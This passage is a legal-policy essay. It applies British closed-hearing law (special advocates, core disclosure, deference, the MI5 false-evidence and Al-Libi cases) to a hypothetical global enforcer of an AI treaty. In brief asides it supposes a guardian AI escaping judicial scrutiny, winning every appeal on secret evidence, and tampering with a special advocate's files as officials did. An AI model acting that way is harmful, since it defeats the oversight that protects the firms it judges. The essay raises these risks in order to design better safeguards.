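The judge must review the declaration once disclosure is complete, and can revoke it at any time if a closed procedure no longer serves justice. Ouseley found that no review had led to a revocation, perhaps because both sides had prepared for disclosure with the review in mind.

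At the trial, the firm attends the open sessions and learns when and where the closed ones will take place. In the closed sessions, the special advocate can question the enforcer's witnesses and present evidence. A treaty agency could send the analyst who interpreted the readings to testify, but if a guardian AI had made the decision alone, it would be the only witness.

The judge then writes two judgments. The open one goes to everyone and gives as much of the reasoning as is safe, while the closed one goes only to the government and the special advocate. The government has five days to object that a draft of the open judgment reveals too much. The rules don't give the special advocate a matching right to argue that it reveals too little, but judges do listen if she tries.

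JUSTICE also complained that there was no library of closed judgments, which made it hard for lawyers to rely on earlier rulings. A worldwide enforcer would make this worse. A court in Kenya might rule in a closed judgment that a certain sensor reads too high. A month later, a court in Brazil might accept the same sensor's readings without knowing of that ruling, while the enforcer would know of it because it is a party to every case.

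### How often Britain uses it

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to 24 June 2025. Ministers made 13 applications. Courts made 16 declarations, seven of them on applications from earlier years, and revoked none. They gave five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases. Eleven of the 13 applications arose in disputes about bringing Afghans to Britain, whereas the Act was a response to Guantanamo claims.

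Three cases on the ministry's list resemble the data-centre firm's more closely. In each, a company challenged an order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or reverse the purchase of a business. In FTDI Holding's case, the court made a declaration four days after the minister applied for one. In the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker, the minister applied in February 2023, but more than two years later the case was still going on and the ministry listed no declaration.

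The third company, the investment group LetterOne, bought a broadband start-up called Upp in January 2021. Britain sanctioned several of LetterOne's owners in 2022, and that December a minister ordered the group to sell Upp, fearing that Russia could exploit the owners' influence over it. LetterOne accepted that there was a risk but argued that limiting its access to Upp's sites, data and staff would deal with it.

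*L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Farbey, 2024) records that LetterOne saw none of the three official assessments behind the order until it sued. Even then it received only gists, which the government had formatted to look like the complete originals. Anyone who mistakes a gist for the whole document will draw false conclusions from what it leaves out. Swift, an earlier judge in the case, criticised the practice, and the government corrected it.

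After a closed hearing, Swift also asked the government to explain how Britain's cyber security agency had been involved. LetterOne learned that two experts with 40 years' experience between them had concluded that its proposal would not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". It asked for the documents behind that conclusion, but Swift refused. LetterOne knew who had rejected its proposal but not their technical reasoning, so it could not challenge that reasoning. The data-centre firm would be in the same position if the enforcer told it only that two senior analysts had studied its maintenance log and found it unconvincing.

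Farbey dismissed LetterOne's challenge in November 2024, 19 months after the minister had applied for a closed procedure. LetterOne had already sold Upp for less than the £143.7 million it had invested. A year after the ruling, it lost an appeal over compensation, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One’s appeal on compensation under A1P1* (2025). An enforcer could not leave a suspect site open for 19 months while a court decided, but an innocent firm whose site stayed closed for that long might go out of business before it won its case.

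### How far judges defer

A judge who has seen all the secret evidence may still decline to decide whether the government is right. LetterOne pointed out that the unit advising the minister admitted it had no expertise in how a broadband company's owners could exploit its network. It argued that the court was therefore just as well placed to judge whether a forced sale was necessary. Farbey disagreed, because the unit could consult experts across government and because Parliament had given the decision to a minister.

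She relied on two earlier cases. In *Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann reasoned that mistakes about national security can be so serious that the decisions need democratic legitimacy and should be made by people voters can remove. In *Begum* (2021), the Supreme Court again held that assessing such risks was the government's job.

*U3 (AP) (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a woman, known as U3, who had lived in territory controlled by the Islamic State. She appealed to SIAC after the Home Secretary took away her British citizenship in 2017. The UK Supreme Court held that SIAC can make findings of fact and consider new evidence, but that its main question is whether the evidence as a whole gives the Home Secretary's assessment a rational basis. The court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that SIAC had to decide whether the facts behind the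 assessment were more likely than not to be true. A risk is only a possibility, so a minister can reasonably act on the possibility that something happened, even if it probably did not.

The firm's appeal could therefore depend on the treaty's wording. If the treaty punishes firms for runs they have carried out, the enforcer should have to prove that this run took place, and a 36 per cent chance would not be enough. If it allows the enforcer to close any site that poses an unacceptable risk, 36 per cent might be enough. Even 16 per cent might be enough, in which case the firm could expose the duplicated clue and still lose. An enforcer that wanted to win its appeals would describe every closure as a response to risk.

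Deference also makes Lord Kerr's objection more serious. Closed hearings are usually defended on the ground that at least the judge can examine the evidence on the firm's behalf, which is less reassuring if the judge asks only whether a reasonable enforcer could have believed it.

The British arguments for deference rest on both expertise and accountability. A treaty agency might have the expertise, but its director would answer to governments, and only very indirectly to voters. Voters could not remove a guardian AI, even if it knew far more than any judge. Its defenders could reply that accuracy is enough, because a judge who overrules an AI that is right 999 times in 1,000 will usually be wrong. To accept that argument, a court would need evidence of the AI's accuracy from cases in which someone had found out the truth independently. A system that closed sites on secret evidence might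 produce very few such cases.

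## What a special advocate can and cannot do

Once the data-centre firm and its lawyers have left the courtroom, only the special advocate is there to argue for the firm. She tries to persuade the judge to let the firm see more of the closed material. She also challenges whatever stays closed by questioning the enforcer's witnesses and pointing out gaps in its reasoning.

Closed evidence can help a party that never sees it. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Courts presume that officials acted properly unless the evidence shows otherwise. According to Ouseley's review for the Ministry of Justice, the group won in the Court of Appeal because closed material rebutted that presumption.

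An advocate can work only with what the other side hands over. The High Court ruled in 2015 that advocates must get the material an official used to justify the facts and conclusions in an assessment, not just the summary that went to the minister. The dispute was between the Home Secretary and SIAC, the tribunal for national security appeals. In the firm's case, the required material would include the electricity readings behind the analyst's report. It might not include readings the analyst looked at and set aside, even though those might clear the firm.

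### Choosing the advocate

The British government's law officers appoint special advocates. Some appellants at first distrusted the advocates because, as the High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, the same law officers were advising the ministers who had locked the appellants up. Some appellants refused to take part. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting appellants nominate an advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and appellants have almost always chosen their own advocates since.

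Officials can still object to the choice. Before each appointment they run a "taint check" to see whether the lawyer knows secrets from earlier cases that she might accidentally reveal when she meets her new client. Ouseley thought the check reasonable but saw no need to make it automatic. The government replied in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024) that every appointment requires one, even a lawyer's first.

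A worldwide enforcer could use the check to remove the best advocates. A lawyer who had acted in ten appeals might know several detection methods, and the enforcer could call her tainted for the eleventh. Someone would also have to decide who grants the clearances. A Chinese firm is unlikely to trust lawyers vetted in Washington, and an American firm would feel the same about lawyers vetted in Beijing.

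### The contact ban

Once the advocate has received the closed material, she may not discuss the case with the firm or its lawyers without permission. The firm's lawyers can still write to her, but she can only acknowledge the letter.

A special advocate normally needs a court order to ask the firm something, and the government can oppose it. Since 2016 an informal arrangement has let her send the request straight to the government's lawyers, who can approve it without involving the judge. Either way, officials check every message for security. In 2024 the ministry agreed to propose writing this arrangement into the court rules.

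The ban exists because the advocate's questions can reveal how the enforcer detects violations. If she asks whether a cooling plant was running on 12 March, the firm will guess that the enforcer was watching its electricity. She may also reveal a source without realising it. A request for the names of three engineers could expose an informant, even if she thought she was asking about shift patterns.

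Asking permission also disadvantages the firm, because the enforcer's lawyers see the question before the firm does and learn which part of their case the advocate thinks is weak. If they refuse, she has revealed her line of attack and still can't put the question to the firm.

The firm's best protection is to tell the special advocate as much as possible before she opens the closed file. If the enforcer has already disclosed that the alleged run took place in March, the firm can give her that month's maintenance log, and she can compare it with the readings in the closed file.

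### Which mistakes she can find

| Mistake in the enforcer's case | Can the advocate find it? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's arithmetic is wrong | Yes |
| Two clues came from the same sensor | Yes, if the file identifies the sensor |
| The estimate is 4 per cent over the limit but could be wrong by 20 per cent | Yes, if the file gives the margin of error |
| Half the chips were off for ten days | Only with the firm's maintenance log |
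| A new cooling plant used the electricity | Only if the firm has mentioned the plant |
| The informant is an engineer whom the firm dismissed | Only if the firm has told her about him |

An able advocate will find most mistakes visible in the enforcer's own papers, but she has little chance of finding an innocent explanation that exists only in the firm's records or an engineer's memory.

In the earlier example of three clues, an advocate who noticed that two came from one sensor could bring the judge's estimate of an illegal run down from about 36 per cent to 16. The advocate would need the firm's help to lower it further. If the firm could explain that the sensor had picked up its new cooling plant, both of that sensor's clues would be worth nothing, and the remaining clue would leave a chance of only 6 per cent.

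The special advocate could try to call an expert, but the expert would need security clearance and would probably never have visited the site. An AI system might help her with the engineering, though it would not know about the cooling plant either.

### What the advocates told Ouseley

The advocates have complained about their working conditions for years. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), by the special advocate Angus McCullough, describes a joint submission that 33 advocates made to Ouseley's review. Together, they had worked on every case under the 2013 Act. They needed official clearance to publish the submission. Their support office requested it on 8 June 2021 and received it on 24 June, six days before the review stopped taking evidence. The advocates also said that officials had objected to them joining wider public discussion of closed hearings.

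The advocates told Ouseley that the government had no real incentive to resolve cases quickly and that it blamed long delays on vague shortages of resources. The government said the advocates made too many requests, and Ouseley said he could not settle the argument. He concluded that the Act was generally working as Parliament intended, but agreed that advocates needed better training, more support staff and a usable database of closed judgments. The need was most urgent in Northern Ireland, where advocates lacked suitable places to read secret papers.

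The advocates also pointed out that the government had said it needed closed hearings to fight damages claims, yet kept settling them. Ouseley found no damages claim on his list that the government had defended at trial. He still called the advocates' argument "a significant over-simplification", because nobody could know how those claims would have ended without a closed procedure.

He did find that the government tended to settle after the argument over disclosure had finished but before it had to release anything to the claimant. By then the advocate and the government knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant did not.

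Suppose the data-centre firm sues the enforcer for $100 million over a wrongful closure. On the open evidence, the firm thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so a settlement offer of $40 million looks generous. But the closed file shows that the sensor was faulty, and the advocate puts the chance at 80 per cent, which makes the claim worth about $80 million. The enforcer knows this when it makes the offer, but the advocate cannot warn the firm.

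Ouseley recommended that advocates be allowed to attend settlement talks if the claimant's lawyers wanted them there. He also suggested exploring ways for them to give general advice on whether an offer was acceptable. The ministry refused to let them attend, saying that such talks usually deal only with open matters, that they take place in buildings unsuitable for secrets, and that advocates are not best placed to judge what they may safely reveal. These objections justify finding a secure room and agreeing the wording in advance, but they don't address the risk that the firm will accept half of what its claim is worth.

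### The refusal to take new cases

On 15 April 2024, before the government had replied to Ouseley, 25 advocates told the Attorney General that they would not accept new appointments. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the most senior rank of barrister. McCullough (2024) wrote that closed cases were more unfair than they needed to be because the government was not supporting the system properly.

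The government published its reply on 29 May, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. It promised a searchable database of closed judgments, more training and an office in Belfast. It also agreed to propose letting advocates file their own written case in the closed proceedings. But it rejected four of Ouseley's 20 recommendations and, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2024), had not consulted the advocates. On 1 July almost every advocate on the list signed a letter of protest. Those who were refusing new cases said they would continue, and most of the others said they were keeping their positions under review.

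The refusal did not stop closed hearings. Ministers applied for a closed procedure in *Al-Libi* on the day the government published its reply, and the two advocates the claimant nominated took the case.

The government has also recruited new advocates. Solicitors Journal reported that junior barristers and solicitors with five years' advocacy experience could apply, and Three Raymond Buildings (2025), a barristers' chambers, announced in June 2025 that one of its members had joined the panel. Nobody appears to have announced an end to the refusal, and the last public statement about it seems to be the one from July 2024. Newcomers can replace the senior advocates who stay away, but they will not remember what the government said in closed hearings ten years ago.

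### Attorney General v BBC

The BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a man known as X, whom the BBC accused of abusing two female partners. X was an informant for MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from broadcasting a story about X.

MI5 has a policy of neither confirming nor denying that someone is an informant, even when the suggestion is false. If it denied false suggestions, people would take its silence about others as confirmation. A senior officer, Witness A, testified that MI5 had followed this policy when it spoke to De Simone. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) explains that this testimony was false. MI5's head of communications had repeatedly told De Simone that X was an informant, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast.

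The false evidence helped persuade the judge to allow a closed procedure. If MI5 had already told the BBC that X was an informant, it had a much weaker reason for keeping that fact from the BBC in court.

The special advocates saw the problem early and, on 13 February 2022, asked for any notes of the conversations. The government answered that there were none. It treated this as evidence that MI5 had kept to its policy, since an officer who departed from it would have made a record. The advocates sent 11 more questions, including whether MI5 had ever made notes, how Witness A could be so sure, and who had spoken to De Simone.

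The answers came on 24 February, five days before the main hearing. At least two were apparently false. The government said that MI5 had made no notes, but the head of communications later told investigators that he almost certainly had. The government also said that MI5 had no policy of recording all calls with journalists, but a written policy required it.

De Simone could have settled the question quickly, because he had taken notes and recorded some of the calls. But the advocates could not ask him without permission, and he did not know they were asking MI5 about it. He had already told the court in an open statement that Witness A's account did not match his memory "in various respects". The government nevertheless told the advocates that nothing the BBC had said was inconsistent with MI5's account.

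MI5 had already told De Simone the secret, so the contact ban did not protect it from him. A judge could not have been sure of that in 2022, and asking a journalist whether MI5 had confirmed that X was an informant might have revealed the answer. But the advocates could have asked him to describe everything MI5 had said in the calls, which would have told him nothing new about X.

Like the advocates, MI5's official watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, suspected the truth but could not overcome a firm denial. In August 2022 his inspectors found a document authorising the head of communications to tell De Simone about X. The Commissioner still believed in December 2023 that this had happened, but he eventually accepted MI5's denial. Carr and colleagues concluded that all these safeguards depend on MI5 being honest.

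In November 2024 De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report the false evidence. The government's lawyers replied that MI5 stood by all of the evidence. They changed their minds after visiting the BBC in December and listening to a recording.

MI5 then commissioned two investigations, which found that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither set of investigators had first asked De Simone for his account. MI5 gave the court an open version of one report and called it "fair and accurate", but the judges read the closed version and disagreed. The open version did not mention the watchdog's inquiry. The judges said they could not rely on either investigation and called for a new one under the Commissioner.

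The new inquiry's report, published in July 2026, found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account", according to *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026). The Home Secretary promised urgent action to strengthen oversight. MI5 had already apologised to one of X's former partners and paid her compensation.

On 3 November the High Court decided not to bring contempt proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers, because doing so would not be in the public interest. Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the court did not rule out a criminal case if the police found enough evidence. An enforcer watching from abroad might conclude that an agency caught misleading a closed court can escape punishment by the judges.

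The BBC was also unusually well placed to catch MI5. It had taken part in the conversations at issue, kept recordings and could afford to keep fighting for three years. The data-centre firm would not have been present when the enforcer's analyst chose which readings to use. It might hold the only record that disproves the enforcer's account and never learn that the record is relevant.

One remedy from the case would help the firm without exposing a detection method. In a statement on behalf of MI5 as a whole, Witness A had passed on what a colleague remembered. The judges said that anyone who gives evidence for an agency in this way must name the people it came from, in closed session if necessary, and say how confident they are and whether anyone has tested their account. Under the same rule, an enforcer's official who testified that "our system detected a training run" would have to say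 who had checked the system's output, and how.

### Al-Libi and the advocate's memory

Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States holds at Guantanamo Bay, is suing the British government. He says its intelligence agencies sent the CIA questions to ask him when they knew, or should have known, that he was being tortured. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had acted in a similar case brought by another Guantanamo prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. When the government proposed a narrow search for documents in al-Libi's case, she used her papers from Zubaydah's case to argue for a wider one. In December 2025 the judge, Chamberlain, ruled in her favour.

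In July 2025, and again in November, Toney had asked officials to collect some of the Zubaydah papers, but nobody had. After she began using them for al-Libi, lawyers at SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, pressed for their return. In January 2026 she proposed keeping them until a hearing on 23 February and said she might ask the judge for permission. An SIS lawyer wrote that the agency was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

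At 14.08 on 20 January a security officer emailed her that he was coming for the papers that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out and did not agree to the removal of notes made by special advocates, but he had already set out. Staff at her chambers let in three officials, one of whom belonged to the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. The officials opened her safe, took the Zubaydah files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They also picked up papers from her separate work for a tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, and put them back when they noticed.

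The government returned everything after a hearing in February, and its chief lawyer apologised for "a collective failure". The special advocates argued that the agencies had wanted to weaken al-Libi's case. Chamberlain declined to find that the SIS officers had acted for an improper purpose. The officers believed that Toney was using the papers in a way the rules did not allow, and Chamberlain accepted that there were general security reasons to object. But he found that their urgency came directly from her use of the papers in al-Libi's case, and that nobody had ever had any basis for suggesting that she behaved improperly.

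He was more critical of the officials' conduct, calling it "glaringly inappropriate" for a member of the opposing legal team to look through her safe. The officials had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags and no opposing lawyer had read them, but appellants could hardly be expected to find that reassuring.

The Special Advocates' Support Office should have protected her. Its staff work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers, but they are supposed to act independently. In 2011 the Supreme Court accepted this arrangement, partly because Lord Mance expected any breach of the separation to come to light at once. This breach came to light when Toney complained the next morning, but by then her papers had gone. Chamberlain said that only the support office should collect papers from advocates in future, and he put off deciding whether the court should do more until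 the government had drawn up new rules.

He sided with the government on using material from one case in another. He held that an advocate receives closed documents for a particular case and needs permission from the judge or the party that supplied them before using them elsewhere. He would certainly have given Toney permission if she had asked. Advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to show that the government was withholding documents in another. He did not want to prevent that, but said they should ask the court first if the government objects.

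This matters when the enforcer is a party to every appeal, because an advocate who learned in one closed hearing that a sensor was unreliable could raise the problem in the next. Using the same few advocates is also the safest arrangement for the enforcer. But the advocate would need a judge who could give permission quickly, and a safe that the enforcer's staff could not open. An enforcer that controlled her clearance, office and computer could do to her what officials did to Toney, and a guardian AI might be able to do it without sending anyone to her chambers.

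### Other ways to represent the absent party

Some British cases proceed without special advocates. In 2026 Apple and several campaign groups challenged the Home Secretary's power to issue secret technical orders to companies, and she refused to say publicly whether she had given Apple one. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe how the Investigatory Powers Tribunal divided the hearing into three parts. Everyone attended the open part, the campaign groups were absent from the private part, and both they and Apple were absent from the closed part. The tribunal's own lawyer made the arguments that would help whoever was absent.

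A lawyer who works for the tribunal takes directions from the judges, so an appellant has less reason to see her as an ally. But the private session is a useful idea. If the enforcer's case relied partly on the firm's own maintenance records, the firm could attend that part without its competitors or the public present.

When Canada first used closed hearings to deport people on security grounds, only a judge looked after the absent person's interests. Its Supreme Court struck down that system in *Charkaoui* (2007) because nobody in the room could answer the secret case on the person's behalf. Parliament introduced special advocates the next year. A second *Charkaoui* ruling, in 2008, held that the intelligence service must keep its original notes instead of destroying them after summarizing them. The special advocates' work in the BBC case would have been easier if MI5 had kept its notes.

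Canadian advocates also need a judge's permission to contact the appellant after they have seen the secret evidence. But in *Harkat* (2014) the Supreme Court told judges to be generous about granting it, and to refuse only if the government shows that contact would create a real rather than speculative risk of harmful disclosure. Under that test, the data-centre firm's advocate could probably get permission to ask for the March maintenance log if the enforcer had already disclosed the dates, but probably not to ask about the cooling plant.

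In American criminal courts, by contrast, the defendant's own lawyer can get a security clearance, read classified documents and keep meeting her client, as long as she does not reveal their contents. The judge can let the government replace some documents with summaries, but prosecutors generally cannot convict a defendant with evidence he has not seen. In *Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to let the jury read uncensored classified documents when the defendant had seen only censored versions. It upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough.

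Cleared lawyers can help in civil cases too. The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, partly on classified evidence. In 2012 another federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have offered the charity a summary of that evidence or let a cleared lawyer see it, but found that the failure had not changed the outcome.

Its own cleared lawyer would suit the data-centre firm best. She would already know about the cooling plant, and she could talk to the engineers every day without each question looking significant. The enforcer would worry that she might reveal secret evidence in those conversations. British judges share that worry, and a lawyer who depends on the firm for her fees has more reason to reveal something than an advocate who does not.

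A court could reduce the risk by approving one long list of questions for every appeal, covering electricity, cooling, staffing, network traffic, deliveries and dismissed employees. Each firm would have to answer the whole list after the advocate had read the closed file. Because every firm would get the same questions, the list would not reveal how the enforcer had caught any of them. The data-centre firm would mention its cooling plant when answering the cooling questions, and the advocate would understand how that answer related to the closed evidence. She would still need permission to ask a follow-up question.

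## How much the appellant must be told

The firm cannot give its special advocate the right maintenance log unless it knows what the enforcer accuses it of doing. European judges decided in 2009 how much a government must tell appellants so that they can help their advocates in this way. This minimum is called core disclosure. Only some appellants have a right to it, but those who do must receive it however strong the case for secrecy. The distinction between the two groups is sometimes hard to defend.

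### The 2009 rule

After September 2001, Britain detained without charge foreign nationals it suspected of terrorism. They could appeal to SIAC, which relied heavily on closed material. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give "effective instructions" to the special advocate. The government could keep its sources and details of its evidence secret. But a hearing was unfair if the open case consisted only of general assertions and the tribunal relied "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

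The court gave an example of an allegation that was specific enough. If the government says a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who saw him there.

It then applied the rule to nine men. Five of them lost, because the government had told them about particular telephone equipment, documents and dated meetings with named suspects. Two won because they had learned little more than which extremist groups they supposedly belonged to. The last two had seen much more. The government had shown one of them evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, and the other evidence that he had raised money by fraud. They also won, because neither had seen the evidence that linked the money to terrorism.

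An enforcer could make the same mistake with the data-centre firm. It might give the firm an hourly table of the site's electricity use in March but withhold its reasons for thinking the electricity was used for training. The firm could agree with every figure and still have no way to defend itself.

The court accepted that Britain faced a public emergency and had compelling reasons for its secrecy, but still found against the government in four of the nine cases.

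Less than four months later, British judges applied the rule to control orders, which restricted a suspect's movements, sometimes almost to the point of house arrest. A minister needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to impose one, and 38 people had been subject to them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords allowed appeals by three men. The government had told one of them, an Iraqi known as AE, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain, allegations he could only deny.

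Lord Hope thought that the right to effectively challenge an allegation set quite a high standard, and that "detail must be met with detail". A government can also become more forthcoming when it must either disclose evidence or withdraw it. Lady Hale said in an earlier case that authorities in other countries, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

### The argument that disclosure would make no difference

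Some closed evidence may be so strong that nothing the suspect said could answer it. The trial judge in AF's case had been "quite sure" that this was true of one part of the evidence. The government could argue that if AF would have lost either way, the secrecy had not harmed him.

Lord Justice Sedley had rejected this in the Court of Appeal. He thought it "seductively easy" to conclude, after hearing only one side, that a case has no answer. Many lawyers, he wrote, have called a respectable witness whose evidence seemed conclusive, then watched ten minutes of well-informed questioning discredit it.

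Lord Hoffmann replied that such reversals are rare, and that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is. He argued that no procedure can rule out every mistake, and that a procedure which freed a thousand guilty people rather than risk convicting one innocent person might not protect the public. He thought the European court had got the law wrong, but he allowed the appeals "with very considerable regret" because Britain had agreed by treaty to accept that court's decisions.

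Judges' experience is a poor guide to how often strong evidence would fail if the appellant could challenge it. That experience comes from open trials, where the other side can attack the evidence. In a closed hearing, the person best placed to attack it never gets to try, so a judge could decide a hundred such cases, get five wrong and never hear the evidence in any of them refuted.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in *AF (No 3)*, was more sympathetic to the government than the result suggests. Because the government only had to show reasonable suspicion, he believed a judge could sometimes be certain that no explanation from the suspect would help. But with such a low standard, suspicion could also rest on a misunderstanding that the suspect might clear up at once, and he did not want fairness to depend on a judge's ability to tell those cases apart. He also expected secret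 reasons to cause resentment among a suspect's family and friends, and thought the public should be able to see justice done. The judges therefore allowed no exception, however strong the closed evidence was.

A guardian AI could use the "no difference" argument in every appeal. Even if only one in every 1,000 sites it closed were innocent, a judge who always accepted the argument would find none of the innocent ones. Lord Phillips's other reasons do not depend on the error rate.

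Lord Scott pointed out that Parliament could expressly authorise hearings that fall below this standard, even if that put Britain in breach of its treaty obligations. The states that create a global enforcer could do this more easily, by leaving core disclosure out of the treaty.

### Where the right weakens or stops

Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer whose brother and cousin were arrested in August 2006 over a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. The police released his brother without charge, and a jury later convicted his cousin. Nobody suggested that Tariq was involved, but the Home Office withdrew his security clearance because it feared that others might put pressure on him. He sued for race and religious discrimination. Two courts held that he was entitled to a gist of the case against him.

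The UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) reversed them. Lord Mance reasoned that detention, control orders and asset freezes all restrict personal liberty, whereas Tariq was claiming damages from the state. A right to a gist would force the Home Office to choose between revealing secrets and paying people with bad claims. He also relied on earlier European decisions. In one, a Swede had lost a job at a naval museum because of a secret police file, and the European court accepted that he could not see the file.

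The case shows the risk of trusting such claims of secrecy too readily. When the employment tribunal wrote its reasons for holding closed hearings, a minister had one paragraph shortened and another removed before Tariq could read them. Eight weeks later the tribunal released the full text. Lord Mance saw nothing in the two paragraphs that seemed likely to affect national security.

The data-centre firm falls between AF and Tariq. Like AF, it is defending itself against a measure imposed on it, but nobody has restricted its directors' movements. A British precedent favours the firm. In 2010 the Court of Appeal gave the protection of *AF (No 3)* to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector. If the firm lost its site and later sued for damages, it would look much more like Tariq. It might then be told less about the same month of electricity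 readings than in its first case.

A court must decide whether the right to a fair hearing applies before it decides how much a person must be told. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees that right when a court decides a person's "civil rights and obligations". European judges have held that this phrase does not cover some uses of state power, including taxation and the deportation of foreigners.

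In *QX* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a British citizen's right to live in his own country was not a civil right in this sense. The man known as QX had been subject to an order controlling his return to Britain, which came with duties to report to the authorities and attend appointments. But those duties interfered with his private life, and both sides accepted that Article 6 applied to his challenge to them.

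The High Court's *C3 v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2026) produced a harsher result. C3 is a British woman who, according to the government, went to Syria to align with the Islamic State. She lives in a camp there with three of her children, in conditions the judge, Jay, called appalling. The camp authorities will let the family go only if the Foreign Office officially asks. The Foreign Secretary agreed to help in August 2024, changed his mind in April 2025 on national security grounds, and refused again that July.

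Jay held in January 2026 that helping citizens abroad is a discretionary act of state, so Article 6 did not apply and C3 had no right to core disclosure. He did so although he thought the consequences for the family were "immense" and all the children were blameless. If the right had applied, he would have put the case at the top end of the scale and ordered the government to disclose more.

A treaty on AI could produce the same result through its wording. If it treats permission to run a large data centre as a favour that the enforcer may grant or refuse, the enforcer could argue that a refusal decides nobody's rights and needs no explanation. European judges have generally treated the withdrawal of an existing business licence as a decision about civil rights, so a firm with a working site would have a stronger reply than one still asking to build. An enforcer with a guardian AI's powers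 might never need to close a site if it could refuse permission for every new one.

### A fixed minimum or compensating safeguards

The European Union's highest court requires a minimum of disclosure even when no one has lost their liberty. *ZZ* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain, then a member of the EU, had refused to readmit. The court held that a state which excludes an EU citizen must always tell him the essence of the grounds, even in national security cases, but may keep the evidence itself secret if revealing it would endanger security.

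British courts have confined that ruling to its context. In *Mr Afzaal Kiani v Secretary of State for The Home Department*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the Home Office had suspended and then dismissed another immigration officer without giving him any reason. He argued that *ZZ* had superseded *Tariq*, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2015.

The European Court of Human Rights has meanwhile become more flexible about cases that do not involve detention. In *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), a senior defence ministry official challenged the loss of his security clearance without being told the reasons for it or having a special advocate. The court held by ten votes to seven that his hearing had been fair, mainly because independent Czech judges had read the whole secret file and could have cancelled the decision. It added that a brief explanation would have been desirable.

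*Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020) shows how far that flexibility goes. Romania had expelled two Pakistani students after telling them little more than which legal provisions they had supposedly broken. Their lawyers had no clearance to read the secret file. The court held that the less a person learns, the stronger the other safeguards must be, and that Romania's were too weak. Article 6 does not cover the expulsion of foreigners, so the students relied on a separate Convention protocol, which Britain has never ratified.

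An enforcer would prefer the approach in *Regner* because it could tell the firm almost nothing and argue that a judge and a special advocate had examined the whole file. But the judge and the advocate would not learn about the cooling plant from that file.

A fixed minimum would also help the enforcer. If its engineers know from the start that every closure order must state the site, the dates and the approximate number of chips, they can design detection methods that produce those facts without exposing anything else. They cannot do this if each court weighs the safeguards differently, because a court that trusts special advocates might accept a single sentence of disclosure while another asks for the sensor readings.

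### Neither confirm nor deny

An enforcer that must describe an allegation can still refuse to say how it found out. The best-known example is MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying that someone is an informant, which it broke in the BBC case. In a 2003 case in Northern Ireland, Lord Carswell gave three reasons against denials. If the government denies that one man is an informant, its silence about the next may look like confirmation. A denial may also turn suspicion on someone else. And if the government denied every suggestion, including the true ones, nobody would believe it.

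An enforcer could treat its sensors the same way. If it truthfully told nine firms that it had no sensor on their power lines and refused to answer the tenth, the tenth would start looking for one. So the enforcer would have to give all ten the same refusal. A gist can undermine this policy without mentioning a method, because its details may let the firm infer one.

That was the government's objection in the UK Supreme Court's *Application by the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland for Judicial Review* (2025). Gunmen killed Liam Thompson in Belfast in 1994 when they fired at the taxi he was in, and his family suspected that the police had colluded with them. At the inquest, a minister claimed public interest immunity over seven folders of police documents. The coroner accepted the claim but decided to publish a gist of the seventh folder.

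The chief constable went to court to stop the first version of the gist. He then proposed a second version, which he thought was too general to do harm. The Northern Ireland Secretary objected to both, and in December 2025 five Supreme Court judges unanimously agreed with him.

They divided the decision in two. The minister assesses how much disclosure would damage national security, and a court must accept that assessment unless it is irrational, is unsupported by evidence or leaves out something relevant. The coroner had been wrong to give the minister's assessment only "proper regard" and then substitute her own lower estimate. But the court alone decides whether the damage outweighs the benefit to justice, and a higher court reviewing the decision must weigh the two for itself.

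The judges preferred the minister's view of the risk to the chief constable's because the minister answers to the public and can consult every agency concerned. Some of those agencies run informants in other countries, who might stop talking if they saw Britain being careless with secrets in Belfast. The court advised public bodies to try to agree before bringing such a dispute to a judge. If they fail, the judge should be guided by the body with primary responsibility for security. A treaty agency might face a similar disagreement if American officials thought a gist harmless and Chinese officials thought it dangerous, so the treaty would have to name the body with primary responsibility.

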